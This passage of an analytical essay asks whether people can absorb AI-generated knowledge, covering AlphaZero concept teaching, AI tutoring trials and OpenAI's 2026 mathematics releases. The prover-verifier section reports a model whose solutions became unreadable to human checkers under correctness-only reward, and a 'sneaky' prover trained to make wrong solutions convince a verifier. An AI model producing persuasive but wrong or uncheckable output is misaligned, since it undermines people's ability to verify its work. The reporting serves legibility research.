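z⁺(t) is the list after t moves of the chosen continuation, and z⁻(t) is the list after t moves of a rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and keeping it small makes most weights zero. The inequality reverses for a concept that AlphaZero's plan is meant to prevent. Setting every weight to zero trivially solves the problem as printed, so a working version needs another condition, such as a minimum margin between the two sides.

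As a small example with invented numbers, suppose the network has only three neurons and the chosen continuation has to beat the rejected one by at least 1.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position A, chosen | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Position A, rejected | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Position B, chosen | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Position B, rejected | 0 | 6 | 1 |

For position A alone, a weight of 0.5 on neuron 1 would be enough, and so would −0.5 on neuron 3. Neuron 3 alone doesn't work for position B, because its value is the same in both continuations. The smallest solution for both positions is therefore 0.5 on neuron 1 and zero on the others. The concept is whatever makes neuron 1 respond, and someone still has to work out what that means in chess.

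To find advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues searched only positions in which the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker earlier version preferred different moves. The earlier version was rated 75 points lower on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess. They also tested the method on concepts that people already know. Directions for the presence of a particular piece gave the right ordering in 99% of new cases, and directions for strategic themes did so in 92%. Strengthening a strategic direction inside the network could also make it solve more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses these directions to choose moves.

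### Testing whether a concept is new to people

To find evidence that AlphaZero knows things people don't, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from human games through the network. One layer represents each position as a list of 16,384 numbers. In that layer, the lists from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 spanned by the lists from human games. The positions themselves were no more varied in AlphaZero's games, so the difference arises inside the network. But a direction is not the same as an idea, so the extra 412 directions may not all be useful chess knowledge.

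They tested each concept separately by trying to rebuild its direction from a limited number k of the main directions in each set of games:

novelty score = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried.

This test is more objective than asking experts whether an idea seems new, but it could still count a known idea as new. The human games show what strong players have played, which may not include everything they know. AlphaZero's network also produced both sets of lists, so a human idea that the network represents badly could appear to be missing from human chess. Some of the players' comments suggest that the novelty was a matter of degree. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's choice in one position technically strong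 but still within the human perspective.

### Teaching a weaker copy of the network first

Most directions the method finds are useless because they describe something familiar or apply to only one position. The researchers picked out the useful ones by testing whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from them.

For each concept, they collected positions that illustrate it. They then chose the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. This version served as the student, since it could play chess but apparently hadn't learned the concept. They trained the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions, then tested it on others it had not seen.

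They also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, because any lesson from a stronger player might help. Students that studied a concept did much better on new examples of it than students that studied random positions. They also did better on random positions, though by a smaller margin, so part of what they learned was how to play better chess. The lessons were also efficient, since AlphaZero would have needed between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of its ordinary training to reach the same level on these positions.

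Schut and colleagues report that this stage removed 97.6% of the concepts and that the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, which left 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates. They link the 97.6% to their rule for choosing a student, but they don't report how many concepts failed because earlier networks had already learned them, how many were meaningless, and how many the student didn't learn in training.

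The last group matters most for whether people can keep up with AI. The researchers define a concept as something one can teach to another agent, so anything the student network can't learn never reaches a person. The method would therefore discard a deep idea that only the finished AlphaZero can use, along with the noise. The remaining concepts are, by design, ones the student network can learn, so they don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge it can't.

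The student is also an uncertain stand-in for a person. It has the same structure as its teacher, so it might easily absorb patterns that people can't. A grandmaster might equally understand from four examples an idea that the student failed to learn from many. The researchers warn that teaching a network may be inherently different from teaching people.

### Four grandmasters before and after instruction

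The players in the final experiment were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first spent two hours on the puzzles, looking for the best move in each, then an hour studying the same positions with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, and the puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the instruction. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reasons for it.

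The published results do not identify the players.

| Grandmaster | Before instruction | After instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but the first accounted for nearly half of the total gain, and the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Counting each player's concepts separately gives 13 cases. The players did better in eight, the same in three and worse in two.

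Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error seems too small. The results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If the cases are independent, these results can't give a standard error below about 0.3. At 0.3, the average gain would still be clearly above zero, but the evidence would be much weaker than at 0.12.

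The experiment had no control group. No players solved both sets of puzzles without instruction, or with lessons on unrelated concepts from AlphaZero's play in between. So the players may have improved because they had practised this kind of puzzle, or because they had realised that the answer was often a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, who routinely look for such moves. However, in their own work with the student networks, a lesson in one concept also improved play in unrelated positions, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed to draw statistical conclusions.

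One of the concepts shows what a player might have learned. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before instruction and two of the four afterwards.

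The concept shared by the four puzzles is hard to state. The researchers describe it as using tactical threats to improve one's pieces and restrict the opponent's, but admit that this may not fully capture it. The player may have acquired a feeling for such positions without being able to explain it. That would still be learning, and chess players routinely rely on such feelings. But it falls short of the understanding that Heidari and Mohseni ask for, which lets people explain and contest a claim. It also falls short of Donald Michie's ultra-strong criterion, because AlphaZero supplied worked examples but no rules, and no group studied the examples alone.

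Other puzzles suggest that some of AlphaZero's play may not be teachable. In one, AlphaZero kept the queens on the board because it had calculated that Black's attack would fail. The grandmaster called a key move in its defence a very nice idea but hard to spot, and said the attack would have worried them. A player who knows the idea still can't use it safely without doing the calculation. Michie called this limit the human window, and even players of world championship strength reached it here.

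Some of AlphaZero's choices aren't worth copying. In a drawn position, it played a move that forced the draw at once, because it treats all drawing moves as equal. The grandmaster called this the worst practical choice, since a human opponent could have gone wrong after any other drawing move. Learning to agree with the program here raises a player's score on the test but worsens their tournament results.

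### Whether the gap has narrowed

Later research has dealt more with how machine-made strategies spread than with the size of the gap. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* examines when people keep using strategies that a machine discovered, and notes that games remain a rare example of this. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* follows human play up to 2024 and describes noticeable improvement among both amateurs and professionals who study with programs.

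Go players, then, have come closer to the level of a fixed program, at least in the opening, but the gains seem to have levelled off. *Computers and chess masters*, which reviews the findings of Choi and colleagues, reports that move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of the first free program's release and stopped rising at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. That might mean the profession will improve further as the older players retire, or only that younger players spent more time with the programs.

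Meanwhile, the programs kept improving. In 2017 AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. A few months later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat it 89–11, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. That score corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points.

*Opening strategies* puts AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo points and says that no human player has passed 3,900. Taken literally, that 1,285-point gap means a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600. This is only a rough estimate, because AlphaGo Zero earned its rating against other programs and the rating is years old. None of these studies rates today's best players against today's best programs, so they don't show exactly how the gap has changed. The essayist Henrik Karlsson concludes that Go players are not keeping up, while Scientific American judged that they had improved,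 but perhaps not enough to beat the programs consistently.

Go players have learned from the programs without catching up with them. This is consistent with the formal definition of learnability, which doesn't require people to learn at any minimum speed. Falling behind does little harm in a game, because nobody has to approve a program's moves before they take effect, and people can still play each other.

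## Whether AI tutors raise how fast and how far people learn

Go and chess players learned from programs that weren't designed to teach. An AI tutor, which explains material and sets exercises in conversation, might teach people better. Any plan to clear the backlog by teaching people with AI depends on whether it does.

A tutor might let people reach the same understanding sooner, which would raise the uptake rate and ease a bottleneck. It might also let them understand something they would never have grasped otherwise, which would raise a ceiling. If a tutored group scores higher after a fixed amount of study, either could be true, because the untutored group might catch up with another week's work or might never catch up. To find out, researchers would have to let the untutored group keep studying until its scores stopped rising. The main trials all end after a set lesson, session or term,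 so they are evidence only about speed.

### A physics lesson at Harvard

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class among 194 students in a Harvard physics course. In the first week, one group learned about surface tension from the tutor at home, while the other learned it in a class built around activities. The groups swapped methods the following week for a lesson on fluid flow.

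The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 4.5 after the tutor and 3.5 after the class, so the gain with the tutor was about 2.3 times as large. Students also spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 minutes in class. Together, these figures suggest that students learned nearly three times as much per hour with the tutor.

That figure is probably too generous. The researchers had final scores from 174 students for the class but only 142 for the tutor. If the students who skipped the lesson at home were less diligent, the comparison favours the tutor. The abstract of the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), no longer gives a multiple and reports only that students learned significantly more in less time.

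Kestin and colleagues also gave GPT-4, the language model behind the tutor, complete step-by-step answers instead of relying on it to solve the problems, and their software led students through each problem in order. This works for textbook physics, but nobody can write such answers for a result that no person yet understands.

### Why students did better in practice and worse in the exam

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports a trial that Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, then students practised problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

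The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. The control group had only their books and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was given the correct solution and common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints without giving away the answer. The table shows average marks out of 100. For the two AI groups, these are the control group's average plus the estimated effect.

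| | Practice | Exam without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. This is probably because the practice marks measured what a student and a chatbot could do together. Students most often asked GPT Base, "What is the answer?" Those who copied the reply got the mark but missed the practice that would have prepared them for the exam.

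Two findings by Bastani and colleagues suggest that students copied GPT Base's answers rather than learning its mistakes. GPT Base solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. If it had taught students its mistakes, they should have done worse on exam problems whose practice versions it often got wrong through faulty reasoning, but the study found no such effect. The researchers also expected students who read the solutions to catch arithmetic errors more easily than faulty reasoning, but the two kinds of error lowered practice marks by similar amounts.

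This evidence is less conclusive than it sounds. The paper's estimates imply that about two thirds of the harm would remain if GPT Base never made a mistake, but this remaining effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Weak evidence also suggests that arithmetic errors carried over into the exam.

GPT Tutor prevented nearly all the harm, but students who used it did no better in the exam than those who used books. Students also misjudged how much they had learned. Those in the GPT Base group did not think they had learned less, and those in the GPT Tutor group thought they had done significantly better in the exam. People may therefore sincerely report that they understand a system's output when they don't.

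Students don't always copy from AI, even when their access is unrestricted. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students unrestricted access to an AI tutor and made others read on their own first. Tutoring helped the students learn and did not replace reading. However, they were preparing for an exam and would be paid for good results, which may have given them more reason to learn. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that has not been peer reviewed, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning.

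### Larger trials in 2026

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest trial so far. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics, over three semesters. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using the tools immediately and which would wait a term. They compared how far each class's exam results had moved from those of earlier years.

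In exams taken without AI, the tools raised students' scores by 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The true effect could be very small or quite large, but the test was demanding because it covered a full term's learning.

Li and colleagues credit the gain to letting instructors design the tools. Their trial can't establish that, because no class received a tool designed by someone else. Instructors who had just built something new may also have taught with more energy.

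*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for doubt, because its AI tutors worked with only two short sets of instructions. Researchers at the company Handshake AI gave 2,383 people an hour of preparation for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Participants had an AI tutor, a human tutor on a video call, or videos unrelated to the test. They took one test beforehand and another, with new questions, afterwards.

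The AI groups gained about 6 percentage points more than the group that watched videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. The AI tutors as a whole were statistically equivalent to the human tutors, with a difference of 0.58 points in favour of the humans. The researchers established equivalence for the combined results and for mathematics, but not for the verbal section. One of the cheapest models matched the human tutors for about 7 cents of computing a session. But Northcutt and colleagues tested many tutors separately for equivalence without correcting for the number of tests, so this result could more easily be due to chance.

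An AI tutor that matches a human one can give far more people the kind of help that few could afford, but it won't necessarily help someone who already has a good tutor learn faster. But for results that only an AI system has worked out, no human tutor exists, so an AI tutor may be the only option.

A school trial of the Medly tutor provides weaker evidence in the same direction. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that pupils preparing for GCSE science, an English school exam, scored 13.95 with the tutor and 11.39 with their usual revision, a standardised effect of 0.33. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who started took the final test, and more dropped out of the group without the tutor than the group with it.

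Based on these trials, a well-designed AI tutor probably helps people learn established material faster. The gain varies widely, and a chatbot that just gives people the answers can reverse it.

### Evidence that tutors extend what people can learn

These studies provide very little evidence for the second claim, that tutors let people learn what they couldn't learn before. In all of them, students studied material that teachers already understood and had taught many times. The experiment in which four chess grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas comes closer to testing the claim, but it was small and had no control group.

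*Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes a tool that might help with newer mathematics. The tool links each step of a proof in ordinary language to its counterpart in Lean, the proof assistant. A reader can see a step worked out on a concrete example or trace which earlier steps it depends on. In a laboratory study, participants described proofs after using this tool or a chatbot, and an instructor preferred the descriptions by those who had used the tool. This is encouraging, but better descriptions are not yet evidence that readers understood something they could not understand before.

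The formal proof could partly replace the answer key that the Harvard and Turkish tutors needed. A tutor could check its explanation of each step against the Lean code, even if no person understood the whole proof. But Lean would not show whether the explanation picked out the right ideas. Even a correct explanation can leave learners worse off than no explanation if it is too demanding, as happened in the experiments with machine-learned game rules.

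A proper trial would take a result that has been verified but is hard to understand, and randomly give some experts an AI tutor and others only the written proof. Both groups would then have to find planted errors and apply the method to a new case without help. If the experts without the tutor stopped improving and those with it went further, the tutor would have extended what experts could learn.

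### Training models to write solutions people can check

A tutor explains a result after a system has produced it. Another approach is to train the system itself to write more clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if people can reliably tell whether it is right.

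OpenAI first trained a language model with rewards for correct answers alone. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. OpenAI says they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on ones written before this training.

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues paired the model, which they call the prover, with a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did. The next verifier trained on solutions from both roles, so it got practice at spotting convincing mistakes.

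Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The reward R in the version that worked best is:

- R = V′ if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role, meaning correct for helpful or incorrect for sneaky
- R = −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role
- R = −1 if V′ is zero or negative

A helpful solution with a V′ of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6 if it is correct and −0.6 if it is not. A correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than average gets −1, however clever it is. In effect, this builds a version of the learnability requirement into training, with the small model as the observer.

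Over several rounds of training, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before training, and many more of them were correct, though fewer than when the researchers rewarded correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. If it can't be avoided, requiring legible output limits what a system can achieve even on school problems.

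The legibility tax may come partly from the design of the experiment, in which the model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates these tasks by having one model solve the problem and training a second to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. Legibility improved without harming accuracy, but the paper leaves tests on people to future work. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) also reports more legible reasoning, again as scored by a language model, after training meant to make a model's written reasoning match how it reaches its answers.

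In the original experiment, training worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but poorly legible. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were also poorly legible. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poor training settings caused this failure, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything useful. If people are like the small verifier, this approach could stop working as AI systems improve.

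Even when this training works, it meets only part of the learnability requirement. Someone who can spot an error in 45 seconds may still be unable to use the method on another problem. Lean already checks formal mathematics far more reliably than people do, so the training is more useful in fields without a proof assistant.

### How long a gain in uptake lasts

Suppose that output starts at a₀ results a year and doubles every D months, while a new tutor raises uptake once, from u₀ to k times u₀. After t months, the share of new results that people learn is:

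share = k·u₀ / (a₀ · 2^(t/D))

The share returns to its old level when 2^(t/D) = k, or after t = D · log₂(k) months. If output doubles every year, a threefold gain lasts 12 × 1.585, or about 19 months.

In the earlier example, AI systems produced 1,200 results a year and people learned 240, or 20%. If people learned three times as fast, they would learn 720, or 60%. Nineteen months later, output would reach 3,600 a year and the share would fall back to 20%. The table gives the number of months for other rates.

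| Gain in uptake | Output doubles every 4 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 times | 6 | 19 | 38 |
| 10 times | 13 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 times | 27 | 80 | 159 |

All these rates are assumptions. None of the trials measures how much faster an expert can take in new results, and the doubling times are only illustrations.

The Harvard study covered a single lesson, so it is weak evidence for a threefold gain in general. A tutor also may not shorten some parts of learning a research result, such as working through one's own examples. If a tutor triples the speed of half the work but not the other half, total time falls only to two thirds, a 1.5-fold gain in speed. That gain would offset about seven months of growth in AI output if output doubles yearly.

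The gain lasts longer if uptake keeps growing. If uptake triples once and then doubles every two years while output doubles every year, the gain lasts 38 months instead of 19. If uptake doubles as fast as output, people keep pace indefinitely. Northcutt and colleagues describe how uptake might keep growing. Better tutors would make people more capable, and more capable people would use the tutors better, which would bring further gains. Their trial tests only the first of these steps.

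Better models might also make better tutors, but the evidence is mixed. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between earlier and later versions of ChatGPT. It suggests this is because the tasks rarely needed the later version's abilities. New research might need them, so the finding may not apply there.

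### Whether people need to learn only the important results

People don't need to learn everything a machine produces, and most of it may not be worth their time. Suppose only one in 100 of those 1,200 results matters. That leaves 12 important results a year, and people can learn 240. Even if output doubles every year, people who learn only the important results can keep up for about 52 months, while a threefold gain from tutoring adds only another 19.

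Learning only the important results just postpones the problem if their share of all results stays the same. People can keep up permanently only if the number of important results grows no faster than the number they can learn. That could happen if most of the extra output consists of minor variations, or if a few ideas explain most of it. Chess offers some support. Only a small part of the eight-piece endgame database exists, but it covers about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in games. The other half would still be missing, and nobody has a comparable record of which new theorems people will need.

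Important results may also depend on minor ones. If people have to learn nine minor results to understand each important one, they have to learn 120 results a year instead of 12, and they keep up for only 12 months.

Someone also has to decide which results matter. Suppose that learning a result takes 100 hours and judging its importance takes two. A group that can learn 240 results a year has 24,000 hours, enough to judge 12,000 results. If AI output starts at 1,200 results a year and doubles annually, judging all of it would take all of the group's time after 40 months, leaving none for learning.

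An AI system could do the sorting, but people would need to check what it discarded. If they examine 300 discarded results at random and find nothing important, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the discards matter. Among 37,000 discards, that could still leave about 370 important results. Understanding the 300 well enough to judge them might also take much of a year's capacity, and a lemma that seems minor may turn out to matter only years later.

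Selection is easier when people asked the question before a machine answered it, because they already know why the answer matters and some of them have usually spent years learning the background.

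## The release of hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026

In 2026 AI systems answered hundreds of questions that mathematicians had asked, many of them decades earlier. The mathematicians lacked time to read the answers, because the output grew from one famous result in May to several hundred on a single day in October.

### The unit distance disproof and its human version

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version of the argument for human readers in *Remarks on the Disproof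 of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

The trick is to build the points in a space of many dimensions and project them onto the plane. Take a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, in a space with f coordinates, each of which is itself a point in the plane. Suppose the lattice contains many steps that have length exactly 1 in every coordinate. Such a step leads from any lattice point to another one, and if we keep only one coordinate of each, the two land in the plane exactly one unit apart. If a region holds n = cᶠ lattice points and each has about sᶠ neighbours of this kind, then:

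number of unit pairs ≈ ½ · n · sᶠ = ½ · n^(1 + log s / log c)

The exponent exceeds 1 by log s / log c. If s is above 1 and both s and c stay fixed as f grows, this excess never shrinks, and the conjecture is false. Erdős's grid uses one fixed, low dimension. The new idea in the model's proof was to let the dimension grow without limit, using lattices from algebraic number theory for which s and c meet these conditions. In the example that Alon and colleagues work out, the exponent is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive excess disproves the conjecture.

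Most of the ingredients were familiar. Mathematicians had already used the same infinite families of number systems to construct error-correcting codes. Once the nine understood how the ingredients fitted together, they could see where the model had made the proof harder than necessary. It used many primes at once and carefully balanced them against the growth of the number system, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed after reading the proof that a single prime was enough. The model also built its number systems in steps of degree 3, although steps of degree 2 are slightly simpler to write down. Alon and colleagues call one part of the AI argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect, and their own complete proof takes about four pages.

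People who can simplify and generalise a proof have understood it, so in this case the learnability requirement would at most have slowed progress. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that the disproof had already inspired further work, and added ten more results. But nine leading mathematicians had concentrated on one famous problem, and few results will get that much attention.

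### A 166-page proof that nobody was known to have read

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that it can, with the velocity becoming infinite in a finite time. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), some ten thousand AI agents produced the 166-page text in 88 hours, with 616,000 lines of Lean code to certify it. When Gamburd wrote, soon afterwards, nobody had said publicly that they had read it all.

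Gamburd argues that this was a new kind of gap. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer to check nearly two thousand cases, but people had devised the strategy and could explain it. Proofs developed with machine help can still be understandable. In August Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used machine help to make progress on the same kind of problem, and Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call.

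Gamburd concedes that people can presumably still read the 166 pages. He expects later proofs to be unreadable, because training rewards a model for proofs that pass the proof checker, whether or not they are clear. OpenAI's own experiment with school mathematics supports this concern: when the model was rewarded only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check.

The Lean code is also a less direct check on the paper than it appears. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) describes a preprint by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found places where the paper and the code don't match. In one, an estimate in the paper requires four additional derivatives, while the formal result it cites uses five. The three do not claim the proof is wrong, but a reader who skips a step because Lean has checked it may be relying on a check of a different step.

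### What OpenAI released on 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub, sorted into 372 families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result together with its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs, so 372 is the closest available count of separate achievements. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI claims that the families include solutions to hundreds of open problems or significant progress on them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) goes further than that claim by treating every family as a solved problem.

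*AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, a report by the Czech broadcaster ČT24 that draws on the New York Times, gives 377 results without explaining the difference from 372. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the number of manuscripts at 719, the total after OpenAI withdrew three on 7 October.

Reports also differ on how many results have a formal proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) says that 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code, or about 34% if the total is 372. Techno-Science and Aryal both give roughly 42% of the main results, or about 156 if each family has one main result. The two figures may differ because they count different things, or because OpenAI added more formal proofs between reports, as it had promised to do. By either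 figure, more than half of the main results had no machine check that outsiders could run.

OpenAI said that it posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its strongest public service. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not release the computing time or the prompts for individual problems. OpenAI also did not say which problems the model failed to solve. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate, because one family may answer several of the problems posed, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

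OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat that claim as unverified until others could use the model and replicate the results. If a result really takes three hours of computing and no human effort, little prevents OpenAI or its competitors from adding thousands more to the backlog.

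### What experts have checked so far

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. It also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that none of the three had a Lean proof, and argues that the rest must be fairly reliable because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake. This incentive is some evidence of reliability, but people can only find mistakes in papers they have read. Many of the manuscripts are more than 100 pages long, so a low error count in the first days mostly reflects how little anyone had read.

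One attempt to digest the release began within the month. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) went through 38 of the 372 families, looking for lemmas, constructions and methods of proof that mathematicians could use elsewhere, and tried to separate new ideas from familiar ones. He also found eleven patterns that run across the results. Work of this kind could raise the uptake rate, because people have to learn a method only once even if it appears in several papers. But while Xie corrected some statements and counts, he did not certify any proof or run any of the Lean code, and he left the questions of whether the ideas are valid, new or useful to later study.

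A result can be easy to state and use in other arguments long before anyone understands its proof. The obvious way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and earlier methods had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. One of the manuscripts lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25, and *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the result came with a Lean formalisation. A computer scientist can cite the new bound without understanding the proof, but someone has to learn the proof to find out whether its idea could lead to a method that is fast in practice.

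The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release described it as the start of the process of human understanding, not the end.

### How long it would take to understand the results

The 377 results took three hours of model time each, or about 1,130 hours in total. Nobody has measured how long an expert needs to understand one of them. If we assume 40 hours, understanding them all would take 15,080 hours, which is about 13 times the model's time and about eight years of work for one expert at 1,900 hours a year.

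That ratio may overstate the model's speed. The three-hour average covers only the results that OpenAI published. If the model spent as long on each of the 4,000 problems it tried, the total was 12,000 hours, not far short of the human figure. The three hours also measure computing resources rather than elapsed time, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) stresses. The larger advantage is that OpenAI can run thousands of attempts at once.

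People can also share the work, but the assumed 40 hours may be far too low for a long paper. If each of the nine mathematicians who digested the unit distance proof had spent just one 40-hour week on it, the total would be 360 hours. The table shows how much the results depend on this assumption.

| Expert hours per result | Total hours | Working years for one person | Weeks for 100 people | Full-time readers needed if such a release came every month |
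| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 15,080 | 8 | 4 | 95 |
| 100 | 37,700 | 20 | 9 | 238 |
| 400 | 150,800 | 79 | 38 | 952 |

The mathematics profession is large enough to work through the October release. Even at 400 hours per result, 100 people could do it in less than a year, and more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a protest against the AI companies' approach. But perhaps only a few dozen people already know the background to a given paper, and they may also be needed for ten others. A specialist in another field would have to learn that background first, which could take years.

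The profession could therefore work through a single release of this size if it wanted to. If a release came every month, hundreds of mathematicians would have to give up their own research to read the output of one model. They could reduce the load by reading only the most important results. thezvi cites a ranking in which the release solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. At 40 hours each, those 90 would take one mathematician less than two working years, though the proofs may depend on results elsewhere in the collection.

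None of this shows whether people can understand every result given enough time. One way to test that would be to give specialists a random sample of the 372 families, perhaps at the workshops and conferences that OpenAI has promised to pay for.

### Whether the proofs are longer than they need to be

Reading time also depends on how well the model writes. If AI-written proofs are hard to read mainly because they are badly organised, better exposition would shrink the backlog.

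Aryal tried to measure this in the formal proofs. A mathematician who needs the same argument three times proves it once as an intermediate claim and then refers to it. In Aryal's method, a program first writes out every such argument in full wherever the proof uses it, which gives a size S. It then calculates the size A that the proof has with the author's own useful intermediate claims, and the size G that it has when the program also names any other repeated piece worth naming. The share of the available compression that a collection of proofs achieves is:

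realised share = Σ log₂(S/A) / Σ log₂(S/G)

Suppose a proof has 100 steps when written out in full, 80 with the author's claims, and 64 with the program's. Each stage shortens the proof by a fifth, so the author has achieved half of the available compression.

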